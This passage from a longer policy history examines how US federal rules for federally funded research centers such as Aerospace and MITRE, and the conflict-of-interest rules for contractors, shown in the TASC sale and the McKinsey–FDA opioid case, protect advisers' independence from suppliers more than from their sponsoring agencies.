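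MITRE had a partial solution to this problem. Under its contract, the Air Force would pay severance and other closing costs if it decided not to renew. Employees therefore had slightly less to fear from a quarrel with the Air Force, though the payments would not have kept MITRE open.

The Air Force Secretary kept the fee. In 1966 he adopted a formula based on the one for commercial contractors, partly because calculating each nonprofit's needs had put the Air Force, instead of the trustees, in charge of dividing up the money. Aerospace therefore kept some control over its income, but nearly all of that income still came from the Air Force.

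### How Aerospace looked after 25 years

By 1985 Aerospace had 4,200 employees and $287 million in annual revenue. The Aerospace Corporation's *The History Of Aerospace* describes the company's expansion after the moon landing into medicine, transportation, energy and body armor. But more than 90% of its revenue still came from the Air Force, according to the Los Angeles Times. By the measure used earlier for RAND, Aerospace had the equivalent of about 1.2 clients.

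There is some good evidence that Aerospace was willing to contradict suppliers. In the early 1970s TRW won the contract for a Navy communications system and designed its satellites with a single antenna to send and receive. Aerospace's engineers said that the antenna would interfere with itself. TRW built a test model, found that they were right and eventually changed the design. Many of Aerospace's first employees had come from a TRW subsidiary, but Aerospace had no stake in TRW's profits. The story comes from Lieutenant General Forrest McCartney, who ran the Air Force's space programs and thought highly of Aerospace. This is only one case, but the Air Force had created Aerospace to catch this kind of mistake.

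It doesn't show much about Aerospace's independence from the Air Force, which presumably also wanted a satellite that worked. Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force official famous for exposing cost overruns on the C-5 transport plane, called Aerospace's people "non-wave makers" and said they were hopelessly compromised because their money came from the offices that ran the programs. Peter Glasser, a space consultant, disagreed, saying that Aerospace's well-being did not depend on whether a program grew or the government abandoned it.

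Glasser's argument is strongest if the Air Force has other work for the engineers. In 1985 Aerospace was deliberately limiting its growth while the military space budget was rising quickly, so the corporation could probably have survived the end of one satellite program. But Fitzgerald also had a point, because a team with a single funder could have more to fear than the organization as a whole, as at RAND.

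Aerospace's president, Eberhardt Rechtin, didn't think it was the company's job to say whether a program was worth having. He compared the company to an architect, who "never makes a value judgment". He said that if asked about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, he could answer only in technical terms. Wohlstetter, who had challenged the Air Force's whole basing policy, would have been a poor fit there.

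## The federal rules for these centers

The Air Force and the Aerospace Corporation spent much of the 1960s arguing about fees, savings and outside work, with few general rules to guide them. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) now settles most of these questions, usually in the sponsor's favor. It requires centers to be objective and independent and has detailed provisions to keep them separate from industry, but it does much less to protect a center whose sponsor dislikes its findings.

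### From the Bell Report to the FAR

On April 30, 1962, two days after Golden reported that he had given in to Collbohm, President Kennedy's budget director, David Bell, delivered a report on government contracting for research. McNamara and other officials had prepared it with him. The Bell Report accepted that the government needed contractors, including nonprofits. But it warned that agencies were losing the scientists they needed to judge contractors' advice, partly because the contractors paid better. It insisted that officials who answered to the president and Congress should decide what research to buy, and it called for higher federal salaries to attract people who could make those decisions well.

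Bell worried more about the government's dependence on its advisers than about their dependence on the government. The criteria that followed in November 1967, when the centers got their present name, reflected similar priorities. As Gallo lists them, a center had to work under federal direction, spend at least $500,000 a year and have a relationship of about five years or more with its sponsor. It also had to get at least 70% of its funding from the government, typically from one agency, so it would no longer have qualified if more than 30% of its funding came from elsewhere.

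In 1984 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House budget office, revised the rules in a policy letter. In 1990 it put the letter's principles into the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The main section, FAR 35.017 (*Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*), sets no minimum share of federal funding for a center. Unlike the 1967 criteria, it also calls for centers to operate "in the public interest with objectivity and independence".

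### Setting up a center

Aerospace is 30 years older than these provisions, but the Air Force would have to follow them to create the company's center today. *Establishing or changing an FFRDC*, the FAR section on new centers, would require the Air Force to show that no existing source could meet its need effectively. The Air Force would also need enough experts of its own to evaluate the center's work, which was Bell's old concern. It would have to give public notice, inform the White House science office, control costs and get the agency head's approval. The center's mission would have to be clear enough to distinguish its work from that of other organizations, and the center could not manufacture in quantity unless a law allowed it.

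The sponsor must also keep its support reasonably steady, but only "consistent with the agency's need". The agency decides what it needs, so the rule offers limited protection against a punitive budget cut.

By law, the Defense Department must also report to Congress and wait 60 days before it funds any center that did not exist before June 2, 1986. Every year since 1993, Congress has included a ban on new defense centers in the department's appropriations, so the Air Force could not set up the Aerospace Corporation today unless Congress made an exception.

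Congress presumably banned new centers to keep their number down, but the ban also gives the existing ones some security. An Air Force Secretary who is unhappy with Aerospace cannot set up a more agreeable center, but could still give some of its work to ordinary contractors or to one of the 15 university laboratories that have similar long-term relationships with defense agencies.

### The sponsoring agreement

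The center and its sponsor then sign a sponsoring agreement, which lasts up to five years and can be renewed. It covers the center's purpose, who owns the buildings if the relationship ends, how the center may use its savings and whether it can work for anyone else. It also forbids the center to compete with ordinary companies for federal contracts, except the contract to run an FFRDC. MITRE's guide *FFRDCs* (2025) presents this ban as part of what a center gives up in return for special access.

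The Defense Department's supplement to the FAR also covers trustees' conflicts of interest. Its section titled *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* bars the department from funding a center that has a trustee on the board of a for-profit defense contractor, unless the department has approved the center's conflict-of-interest policy for its trustees.

The FAR also requires a center to disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. In the early 1960s, Aerospace refused to tell the Air Force how it spent its fees, which it could not do now. The Defense Department's main policy for its centers is Instruction 5000.77, *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018). Under it, the department decides whether a center should receive a fee at all and how the center may use its retained earnings. Trustees therefore have much less discretion over the fee than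 the science advisers argued for in 1966.

These rules make sense because a center's savings come from public money. But savings also let a center keep operating during a dispute with its sponsor, and under these rules the sponsor knows how long the center could last and can influence it.

### What work a center may do

All of a center's work must fit its mission or special skills. An office that wants help from a defense center must justify using an FFRDC instead of another source and write a project description covering the research design, method, schedule and expected products. The center's primary sponsor then decides whether to approve it.

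In the instruction's list of sponsors, last revised in 2019, the primary sponsor of both Aerospace and RAND's Project AIR FORCE is the Air Force's assistant secretary for acquisition, the official responsible for buying its weapons. Fitzgerald complained in 1985 that Aerospace got its money from the offices that ran the programs it judged, and the rules allow a very similar arrangement.

LeMay's description of intercontinental warfare would not be approved as a project description under this process. The instruction allows centers to do independent research on problems the department may face later, but this freedom now depends on the terms of each center's agreement and contract.

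Congress limits the centers' defense work to 6,053 staff-years, according to the Department of Defense web page *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)*. The five study and analysis centers share 1,148 of these, or about 230 each on average. Congress can set separate limits for intelligence work, and work for other departments does not count toward the 6,053.

The Pentagon's research and engineering office divides the staff-years among the primary sponsors, who choose which requests to accept. Because demand exceeds the available staff-years, a center can annoy one customer and still have enough work. This protects it less when that customer is the primary sponsor, who can move the center's staff-years to other work.

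The FAR lets a center work for other agencies when private companies cannot do the job. A defense center also needs its primary sponsor's approval for each such project, and the project must not interfere with its defense work. Defense centers cannot do commercial work.

The rules are looser for the organization that runs the center. MITRE and RAND can work for public agencies and nonprofits outside their FFRDC contracts, provided the work does not create even the appearance of a conflict. The Defense Department will not normally let them work for profit-making companies, though it makes an exception for universities. To protect academic freedom, it also lets universities keep their unrelated activities private, so MIT can disclose less about its other business than MITRE can. If that business conflicts with the center's public purpose, the department can close the center.

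### Review and termination

Before a sponsor renews an agreement, it must review whether it still needs the center and whether someone else could do the work. It must also judge how well the center is managed and how well it has kept its objectivity, independence, speed and expertise. The head of the agency then decides whether to renew the agreement.

This makes the sponsor the judge of its adviser's independence, which is reasonable for conflicts involving suppliers. An Air Force official who finds that an Aerospace engineer owns shares in a rocket company has every reason to object. But that official is a poor judge of whether Aerospace defers too much to the Air Force, because he may see deference as good service.

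At the Pentagon, the under secretary for research and engineering must approve every review, so someone outside the Air Force has to approve the review of Aerospace. But the instruction also names the under secretary as the primary sponsor of MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, so the same office conducts and approves that center's review.

Primary sponsors also assess their centers every year. The instruction requires them to consider at least technical quality, responsiveness, value and timeliness, but it does not list candor. An official who gets a correct, punctual report that his program will fail may sincerely give it a low score for value.

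If a sponsor decides to leave, it has to tell the other agencies that use the center and give them a chance to take over as sponsor. If none does, the center closes. This is probably the FAR's best protection against an angry sponsor. It would help a small center more than Aerospace, because few agencies could quickly find the $1.3 billion of federal research money that Aerospace spent in fiscal 2024.

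The FAR does not require a sponsor to show that a center did anything wrong before ending its sponsorship, and it gives the center no right of appeal. A sponsor can also keep the center open but stop sending it work. In 2025, for example, the Pentagon ended all the tasks the Institute for Defense Analyses was doing for one office.

In practice, sponsors rarely end their sponsorship of a center. Battelle, a nonprofit, has operated Pacific Northwest National Laboratory under the same contract since 1964. This stability gives a center's staff some reason to feel secure, but they also know they will probably deal with the same agency for decades.

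### The 2025–2026 rewrite

In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the whole FAR. The rules for FFRDCs moved from section 35.017 to sections 35.401 through 35.409 but stayed almost the same. Koses (2025) described them as "retained with plain language improvements" in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 35*, a memo to contracting staff at the General Services Administration.

That is a fair description, although a few of the improvements could matter. Schwabe's *FAR Part 35* (2025) compares the old and new texts line by line. The old text said the government did not intend centers to use their special access to compete with private firms, while the new text says they "must not". The new text also drops profit-making organizations from its examples of outside clients that a sponsor might allow. Because these are only examples, a civilian sponsor could probably still allow such work.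 Defense centers could not do it anyway.

The new text also reduces the public notice required for a new center. Agencies previously had to publish at least three notices over 90 days. The FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* (2025) requires only one, at least 90 days before the agency establishes the center. Companies that object still have time to comment but are a little more likely to miss the announcement.

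Nearly all agencies adopted the new text as a temporary departure from the old one. The White House budget office then began making the temporary rules permanent (OMB, 2026). The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, published its proposal for the part that covers FFRDCs on September 18, 2026, and took comments until October 19, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The proposal gave no date for a final rule.

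The 2025 text did not change the sponsor's powers. The sponsor still defines the mission, sets the limits on outside work, reviews the center and decides whether to renew.

### Who decides whether a finding comes out

Under the FAR, a center owes its duty of disclosure to its sponsor, so the public has no claim under it. A separate provision says agencies "should" share research results with the rest of the government and the private sector, subject to their own rules on security and data. A sponsor could easily withhold an embarrassing study under that wording.

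The Defense Department requires each sponsoring agreement to describe how the center's work will be reviewed before publication, but Instruction 5000.77 sets no time limit for reviews and does not specify grounds for refusal. A stricter standard contract clause applies to defense work that may involve sensitive but unclassified information. It forbids contractors to release such information without the contracting officer's written approval, with exceptions that include fundamental research.

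The Federal Acquisition Regulation's requirement of objectivity supports an engineer at the Aerospace Corporation who writes that a satellite will fail. But the government usually decides whether anyone outside it can read her report. Sponsors often agree to publication, and RAND has published many studies it wrote for the Air Force, including Vick and Ashby's review of RAND's work on air bases. Still, an author who needs permission to publish has a reason to think about how the sponsor will react before she writes her conclusion.

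As one useful check, the instruction requires centers to send the results of all defense-funded work to the Defense Technical Information Center, the department's central archive, unless they are top secret or fall into a few other highly sensitive categories. This makes it harder for the office that ordered a study to suppress it, because another copy exists. But the office responsible for a document decides who may see it. A skeptical official elsewhere in the Pentagon might find the report on the satellite, while a reporter probably would not.

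### Which independence the rules protect

The table below sorts the main rules by their likely effect on each kind of independence. Some of these judgments are debatable, particularly the one about disclosure, which helps a sponsor find conflicts of interest but also lets it watch the center closely.

| Rule | Independence from suppliers | Independence from the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| No organizational conflicts of interest | Protects | Little effect |
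| No manufacturing in quantity | Protects | Little effect |
| Limits on trustees who serve on contractors' boards | Protects | Little effect |
| No competing with private firms | Protects | Weakens |
| No commercial work at defense centers | Protects | Weakens |
| Full disclosure to the sponsor | Protects | Weakens somewhat |
| Sponsor's approval of work for other agencies | Protects somewhat | Weakens |
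| Sponsor's control of fees and savings | Little effect | Weakens |
| Long relationships and steady support | Little effect | Protects somewhat |
| Other agencies' chance to take over a center | Little effect | Protects somewhat |
| Copies of defense research in a central archive | Little effect | Protects somewhat |

Seven of the 11 rules protect the center's independence from suppliers, mostly through specific prohibitions that an auditor could check. Three weakly protect its independence from the sponsor. Five make the center more dependent on its sponsor, though four of these also help keep it separate from suppliers.

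Organizations can still reduce their dependence on a single sponsor under these rules, as MITRE and Aerospace show. MITRE's six centers spent about $2.4 billion of federal research money in fiscal 2024, by Gallo's figures, and the largest, for the Pentagon, accounted for 60%. If each center counts as one client, MITRE's concentration score is about 0.40, equivalent to having 2.5 equal clients. Aerospace runs only one center, but other agencies can use it with its sponsor's permission.

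MITRE could diversify across six centers because an exception in the federal rules lets a center compete to run another FFRDC. Spending at its Homeland Security engineering center fell by 36%, or about $90 million, in fiscal 2025. That was less than 4% of what MITRE's six centers had spent the year before. A similar percentage cut at Aerospace, which runs only one center, would have eliminated more than a third of its FFRDC work.

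This kind of growth protects MITRE from any single department, but all six centers depend on federal agencies. RAND has diversified further, and 38% of its outside income comes from sources other than its direct federal research awards. The rules make diversification harder but don't prevent it, and a center's dependence also reflects choices by the organization that runs it.

### The case for limiting outside work

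The ban on commercial work is easy to defend. If Aerospace could advise rocket companies for a fee, it would depend less on the Air Force, but it might have to judge a client's rocket. The client's competitors would then stop handing over the test data that makes Aerospace useful to the Air Force.

Private companies also have a fair complaint about centers that look for other clients. The government pays to build up a center's staff and facilities and gives it contracts without competition. If a center used those advantages to win ordinary work, it would be competing with firms that had to pay for their own staff and facilities.

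Sponsors have their own worry, which Gallo calls "mission creep". The Air Force has paid for decades of experience with its rockets and would not want the best engineers working on trains for someone else. A 1995 task force on the Energy Department's laboratories warned that they should not use their skills to justify expanding into fields that others already served well. That department's Office of Science allows its laboratories to work for others but requires an in-depth review once the amount of such work passes a set threshold.

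These arguments are weaker when the other client is a federal agency or a charity. A hospital study for a foundation would not give MITRE a stake in any radar, and separate staff could do it without delaying the Pentagon's work. The Defense Department largely accepts this and lets the parent organization take such work outside the FFRDC contract. A sponsor could safely go further and agree in advance to approve civilian work up to some share of a center's budget, which would give the center some income that an offended official could not veto.

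### What the auditors found

In 2019, GAO found that all five of the Pentagon's study centers had proper conflict-of-interest policies, which suggests that the rules on suppliers work reasonably well. GAO's later reports were mostly about whether agencies knew enough about their own centers.

In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon's research and engineering office received the five-year reviews but was not guaranteed access to the performance data that sponsors collected each year. GAO recommended that the department require sponsors to share this data. Having it would help the office spot duplicated work and might also show whether a sponsor's scores for a center fell sharply after an unwelcome report.

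Gallo also describes a 2024 GAO report on Homeland Security, which found that the department's check for overlapping research might miss some of its centers' projects. The office managing the centers also relied on incomplete surveys of the officials who used their research, and did not fully analyze the written comments. GAO wanted the office to make better use of this feedback. That is sensible, but the officials surveyed are the ones who ordered the studies, so a center that takes their ratings more seriously will have a stronger reason to please them.

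According to Gallo's summaries, neither the 2022 nor the 2024 report tested whether centers had softened their findings. Softening would be much harder to audit than a conflict-of-interest policy, because an auditor would need early drafts and candid interviews with people who wanted the next contract.

Sponsors don't always enforce the rules against their centers. In 2009 NASA's inspector general found that the agency had not assessed possible competitors for running the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, as the Federal Acquisition Regulation required, and so could not tell if it was getting the best value. A sponsor that has worked with the same center for decades may be too comfortable to look for another.

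### Competition and the 2026 audit proposal

Industry's answer is more competition. In 1997 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Defense Department, said that the lack of competition for much of the centers' work was unjustified and bad for the department in the long run. The Professional Services Council made a similar argument about systems engineering in 2012, though it conceded that FFRDCs had laboratories and test facilities that neither the government nor private contractors could match.

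The Energy Department has the most experience with holding competitions for contracts to run whole centers. From fiscal 1998 to 2009, Congress required it to hold one for each contract unless the Secretary gave a detailed reason not to. The department said in 2009 that a competition took about 18 months of staff time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million. It thought most of the new contractors had performed no better than the old ones. The department wasn't a neutral judge, because it disliked having to hold competitions, but later events at Los Alamos give its view some support. After safety problems there, the department chose a new operator in 2018, and one of the winning team's three partners was the University of California, which had also helped run the laboratory under the previous contract.

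Competition could also make centers less candid. An operator facing a rebid in 18 months would have to consider how the officials scoring the proposals would view its latest report. Without any competition, though, a center can become complacent, and its sponsor may never learn that another operator would have told it more. Independent reviewers could lessen both problems. In 2016 the Defense Business Board recommended that outside experts examine each defense center, including the quality of its work, every seven to ten years.

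A newer proposal would also have outsiders review the centers, but mainly to look for overlap with industry. In 2026 the Ronald Reagan Institute, a conservative policy organization, recommended an audit of the military's own laboratories, the FFRDCs and the university research centers. According to Defense One's *Defense Business Brief*, the Pentagon's Science, Technology, and Innovation Board would lead the audit, and Congress's defense committees would have a role. Eric Snelgrove, who contributed to the recommendation, said the aim was to keep public research from duplicating or competing with commercial work. He also said the government would always need independent experts and testing.

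This is a good question for hardware. If a startup already sells a suitable drone, the Pentagon has little reason to pay a laboratory to invent another one. The question is harder to apply to advice. A consulting firm could probably write a competent study of whether the Air Force should buy that drone, and an auditor might then decide that Project AIR FORCE was duplicating the private sector. Before moving the work to the firm, the auditor would need to ask whether the firm also advised the drone's manufacturer.

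## Conflict-of-interest rules for advisers that also sell

An FFRDC must stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, but an ordinary contractor doesn't have to. A consulting firm can advise both an agency and the companies the agency regulates, and a weapons maker can own a unit that advises the Pentagon, provided contracting officials deal with the conflict under subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR).

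### Three kinds of conflict

The three categories of conflict that are now standard come from *Aetna Government Health Plans*, a 1995 Government Accountability Office (GAO) decision on a military health contract. The GAO rules on complaints from losing bidders. Subpart 9.5 itself doesn't sort conflicts into types.

- Unequal access to information: while working on one government contract, a firm sees nonpublic information that could help it win another. For example, an engineering firm reviews a radar maker's costs for the Navy, then bids against that company.
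- Biased ground rules: a firm helps write the requirements or scoring for a contract that it could win. For example, a software company drafts the specification for a database and includes a feature that only its own product has.
- Impaired objectivity: a firm's other interests give it a reason to provide less than impartial advice. For example, a satellite maker's consulting unit evaluates tests of its parent's satellite.

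Unequal access and biased ground rules mainly harm rival bidders. Impaired objectivity instead harms the agency, which may buy a bad satellite because its adviser judged it too leniently. None of the three requires dishonesty. For example, the software company's engineers may sincerely believe that every database needs their feature.

### Which remedy fits which conflict

The surest remedy is to avoid the conflict. An agency can do this by writing its own requirements, hiring an adviser with no stake in the result, or barring the adviser from a later contract. A less drastic remedy is a firewall, in which the firm uses separate offices, files and computer systems to keep the people who hold sensitive information apart from those who could use it.

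| Kind of conflict | Remedies that fit | Effect of a firewall |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access to information | A firewall, or giving every bidder the same information | Keeps the information from the people preparing the bid |
| Biased ground rules | Barring the firm from the resulting contract, or having the agency write the requirements | Does little, because the requirements may already favor the firm |
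| Impaired objectivity | Choosing an adviser with no stake, or giving the conflicted tasks to another firm | Does little, because the firm still gains from a favorable answer |

A firewall doesn't restore an adviser's objectivity. Suppose a manufacturer expects a $40 million profit if the Air Force buys its satellite, and its consulting unit earns $1 million for reviewing the design. If a harsh review would lower the chance of a sale by ten percentage points, it would cost the parent company $4 million on average, four times the consulting fee. A firewall can stop the consultants from passing a rival's designs to the factory, but the parent would still lose the $4 million, and the consultants know they work for that parent. GAO has called firewalls "virtually irrelevant" to this kind of conflict.

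Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict, but officials need to know about a conflict before they can choose a remedy. A waiver leaves the conflict in place. An agency head, or a senior official acting for the head, can waive the rules after deciding that applying them would not serve the government's interest. The waiver request must be in writing and explain the extent of the conflict.

### From the 1963 directive to subpart 9.5

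In June 1963 the Defense Department issued Directive 5500.10, which turned the lesson of Space Technology Laboratories into general rules. It restricted sales by companies that had provided systems engineering or written specifications, and it required advisers to protect other firms' secrets. These rules became part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) when it took effect in 1984. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*, describes them as "basically unchanged since the 1960's".

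The main ban is still in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). *Providing systems engineering and technical direction* (2026) bars a company that does this work for a system, but isn't responsible for building it, from supplying the system or its major components. The company also can't work as a subcontractor or consultant to a supplier of either. The ban applies only to that system. In one of the FAR's examples, a company that directs the engineering of a submarine's power plant can't sell the Navy the turbines or propellers, but it can sell navigation equipment for the same submarine.

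The FAR's rules are much looser for companies that develop new technology. A developer can go on to manufacture what it designed, even though it knows far more about the design than its competitors do. This advantage counts as unavoidable and therefore fair under the FAR, because the government wants the most advanced firms to do the development. A company can also provide specifications for its own product if the government asks for them. Officials know the company wants to sell its product, so they are less likely to mistake its specifications for neutral advice.

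Keeping advisers separate from sellers became harder as defense companies merged in the 1990s and 2000s. A manufacturer that bought another company sometimes acquired a consulting unit whose clients were buying the manufacturer's weapons. The Pentagon had also started to rely on lead system integrators, contractors that manage a whole program and help choose who builds the parts. Boeing had this role in the Army's Future Combat Systems, an expensive family of vehicles and drones that the Pentagon canceled in 2009.

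In May 2009, President Obama signed the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act, which gave the Defense Department 270 days to write stricter conflict rules for major weapons programs. The department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* contains the current version. A contract for systems engineering and technical assistance on a major program must bar the adviser and its affiliates from developing or producing the weapon, whether as a contractor or a major subcontractor.

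Officials can't waive this ban, but it doesn't apply if the head of the contracting organization decides that the department needs the firm's expertise and that the firm can still give unbiased advice. In practice this exception might not differ much from a waiver, although the head can't delegate the decision.

### Northrop Grumman sells TASC

TASC, originally The Analytic Sciences Corporation, advised intelligence agencies and the military on satellites and other complex systems. Northrop Grumman, which built satellites and weapons for some of the same customers, acquired TASC when it bought Litton Industries in 2001. In November 2009, less than six months after Obama signed the reform act, Northrop agreed to sell TASC for $1.65 billion to investors led by General Atlantic and Kohlberg Kravis Roberts. The sale closed the next month. TASC had about 5,000 employees and annual revenue of roughly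 $1.6 billion.

Northrop said it was responding to the government's new conflict-of-interest standards, but neither the act nor the FAR required it to sell TASC. It could have kept TASC and continued to negotiate firewalls and other safeguards with each agency. The act made keeping TASC riskier because the new ban would cover affiliates. If TASC accepted a small contract to advise on a satellite program, the Pentagon could bar all of Northrop from building the satellite.

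Northrop also had to guess how strict the ban would be. The Defense Department missed its February 2010 deadline and issued the final rule that December, a year after the sale. It had first proposed rules for a wider range of contracts, but the final version covered only major weapons programs, so Northrop may have given up more business than it had to. Lockheed Martin made a similar choice in 2010, when Veritas Capital paid $815 million for its unit that did systems engineering for intelligence agencies.

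There is no public case of TASC slanting its advice to help Northrop. This is weak evidence that it never did, because much of its work was secret. But the sale removed a conflict that firewalls could not. A TASC engineer who found a fault in a Northrop satellite no longer had to worry that reporting it might lose her parent company a contract.

The sale probably didn't make TASC more independent of its government clients. It still got most of its revenue from them, and it no longer had a large manufacturer to support it if one of them canceled a contract. The sale also didn't permanently separate TASC from other companies' interests. TASC merged with Engility, another government contractor, in 2015, and the larger contractor SAIC bought Engility in 2019, so officials had to check for new conflicts each time.

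### McKinsey, the FDA and the opioid makers

The 2009 act did not cover consultants to agencies outside the Defense Department. The consulting firm McKinsey had been working for both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and monitors their safety, and companies that made opioid painkillers. The FDA had awarded McKinsey more than $140 million in contracts since 2008. According to the Justice Department, Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, paid the firm about $93 million from 2004 to 2019.

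*The Firm and the FDA*, an April 2022 report by the Democratic staff of the House Oversight Committee, identified at least 22 McKinsey consultants who had worked for both the FDA and opioid makers on related topics, some of them at the same time. McKinsey helped the FDA reorganize offices that dealt with drug safety while advising Purdue on how to handle the agency's safety requirements and sell more OxyContin. In a 2014 email seeking more work from Purdue, a McKinsey consultant mentioned that the firm had supported the FDA for over five years.

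Subpart 9.5 required the FDA's contracting officers to identify significant potential conflicts and resolve them before awarding a contract. It had no standard clause requiring bidders to disclose their other clients, but the FDA's contracts with McKinsey had their own conflict provisions. ProPublica reported in October 2021 that McKinsey had never told the FDA about its work for opioid makers.

Bob Sternfels, who led McKinsey, told the committee there was no conflict because the firm had advised the FDA on administration and operations, not on particular drugs. This is a partial defense, since the investigation did not show that McKinsey had changed an FDA decision about an opioid. But a consultant who redesigns a drug-safety office can affect how quickly it notices a dangerous drug without discussing specific products. McKinsey should have told the FDA about its work for Purdue and let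 the agency decide whether the FDA consulting was purely administrative.

The FDA also failed to ask which drug companies McKinsey was working for and whether the same consultants would serve both them and the agency, which were obvious questions because the firm was well known for advising the industry. Consultants moved between the FDA and Purdue, so McKinsey had no effective firewall between the two clients, and even an effective one would not have removed its interest in keeping Purdue as a client.

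Lawsuits and journalists exposed the conflict long after the FDA had awarded most of the contracts. In February 2021 McKinsey agreed to pay $573 million to settle states' claims over its work for opioid makers. In December 2024 it agreed to pay $650 million to resolve federal criminal and civil investigations. The investigations mostly concerned its sales advice to Purdue, but the civil settlement also covered an allegation that it had failed to disclose its conflict to the FDA.

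### The 2022 act and the rule now in force

A month before the House investigation appeared, two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a bill to tighten conflict rules government-wide, according to Chvotkin's *New Law Requires FAR Changes on Organizational Conflicts of Interest*. President Biden signed it on December 27, 2022. The *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act* (2022) required the FAR Council to define the three kinds of conflict and provide contract clauses requiring disclosure. It also required an example in which a regulator's consultants work at the same time for a company it regulates, which closely resembles the McKinsey case.

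The council's 18-month deadline passed in June 2024, and it published a proposal in the Federal Register in January 2025. The proposal, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), would require bidders to disclose all relevant information about conflicts of interest when the work might create one, and to report new conflicts during the contract. Some agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy Department, already had similar requirements. For most purchases, the proposal would exempt commercial products but cover commercial services such as consulting, which could matter to AI companies.

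The proposal would also give contracting officers more freedom to accept the risk of impaired objectivity, if they thought the risk was manageable and the benefits of hiring the firm outweighed it. They could not do this for unequal access or biased ground rules. An agency might therefore learn about a conflict like McKinsey's and hire the firm anyway. Knowing would still help, because officials could check the advice more carefully or keep the firm away from sensitive work.

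The Trump administration then rewrote the FAR before the proposal was adopted. The council had planned to move the conflict rules to Part 3, on improper business practices, but the rewritten Part 3 left them out. The Department of Commerce (2025) told its contracting staff that later policy would cover them.

Subpart 9.5 therefore still applies. Schwabe's *Part 9* (2025) compares the old and rewritten text and shows that most changes to the subpart were minor, such as replacing "shall" with "must". The Defense Department adopted the rewritten version on February 17, 2026, along with its own stricter rules for major weapons programs.

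The department's rules also let only the Secretary and certain Senate-confirmed senior officials grant waivers for consulting services. This limit follows Congress's fiscal 2024 law on consultants with foreign clients, such as the Chinese and Russian governments.

The FAR Council's September 2026 proposals include a permanent version of Part 9. Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the last group of proposals for the wider rewrite is still to come. More than two years after the deadline in the 2022 act, the government still has no general rule that would have required McKinsey to disclose its work for Purdue.

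### Who enforces the rules

The contracting officer, who signs the contract, has the main responsibility and must look for conflicts early, preferably with help from lawyers and technical experts. But under subpart 9.5, officers should also avoid unnecessary delays, burdensome requests for information and excessive paperwork. They have to document their judgment only if they find a substantive issue.

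The rules also make it easier to hire a firm with a conflict than to reject one. An officer who wants to withhold a contract must explain the conflict to the firm and give it a chance to respond. If the contract is worth more than $1 billion, a Pentagon officer must also brief a senior purchasing official before rejecting the firm's plan for managing the conflict, but not before accepting it. These steps protect companies from careless accusations, but they also give an officer in a hurry a reason to accept a weak plan.

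Losing bidders are an important check on conflicts of interest because they can file protests with GAO or the Court of Federal Claims. They know their industry and have a strong incentive to find conflicts that the contracting officer missed. In January 2006, GAO upheld a protest by Alion Science and Technology against a contract to analyze the military's use of radio frequencies. The winner, ITT, also made radio equipment, and GAO found that the Defense Information Systems Agency had not properly considered how often ITT's advice would affect its own products. Later that year, GAO accepted a revised plan that gave conflicted work to a subcontractor.

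A protester needs hard facts, and the courts give considerable weight to the contracting officer's judgment. In a dispute over an Army hospital at Fort Benning, Georgia, GAO upheld protests because a company that had advised the Army on the project was discussing a merger with the winning builder's design firm. The Army canceled the contract, but a federal court restored it. An appeals court agreed in *Turner Construction v. United States* (2011), finding that GAO had not given the officer's investigation enough deference. An agency can also issue a waiver after a rival protests, and GAO then usually checks only whether the agency followed the proper procedure.

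Protests are also much better at exposing some conflicts than others. A competing manufacturer can usually find out that a rival owns a consulting unit, but a consulting firm's client list may be secret. Rivals also have little reason to investigate after they have lost, though the consultants might take on a new client while doing the work. Unsurprisingly, it took lawsuits and journalists to expose McKinsey.

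Like the rules for FFRDCs, subpart 9.5 does little about advisers who defer to the agency that pays them. The 2025 proposal defines impaired objectivity broadly enough to include any incentive to give less than impartial advice. According to its summary, though, the proposal's examples concern a firm's relationships with other parties. A contracting officer would probably not see a conflict of interest if a consultant told FDA managers what they wanted to hear in the hope of another contract.

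### Industry's objection

Contractors have long argued that strict rules keep the government from hiring the people who know the most. An engineer who has built several satellites may notice a problem that a lifelong reviewer would miss. A ban on later work can also discourage good companies from advising. Few manufacturers would accept a $5 million advisory contract if it barred them from competing for $500 million in production work.

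Under Defense Department rules, officials should resolve conflicts of interest in ways that preserve competition and access to experienced contractors. The rules also forbid blanket restrictions on particular ways of resolving a conflict, unless the ban for major weapons programs or the circumstances of a purchase require them. This makes sense in a specialized field where only three or four companies understand the technology and all of them want to sell it.

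But the government can use a manufacturer's knowledge without relying on the manufacturer for neutral advice. It can ask several companies to criticize a design, then have an adviser with no stake judge their arguments. Subpart 9.5 already partly allows this, since a company that helps write a work statement can still compete for the contract if at least one other contractor also helped prepare it. TASC's engineers also kept their expertise when Northrop sold the company.

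The Defense Department's rules for major weapons programs also require agencies to get systems engineering advice from FFRDCs or other sources independent of the program's contractor. Aerospace and MITRE can provide this advice in at least some fields, within their limit on staff-years. Congress could raise the limit, but the contractors who complain that conflict rules keep out experts would probably also complain about losing more work to the centers.

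## Universities that gave up classified laboratories, 1967 to 1973

Several American universities gave up military laboratories because their students and professors objected to secret research and to the war in Vietnam. Conflict-of-interest rules covered neither objection, so these cases differ from Northrop Grumman's sale of TASC some forty years later, which was over conflicts of interest.

### How universities came to run secret laboratories

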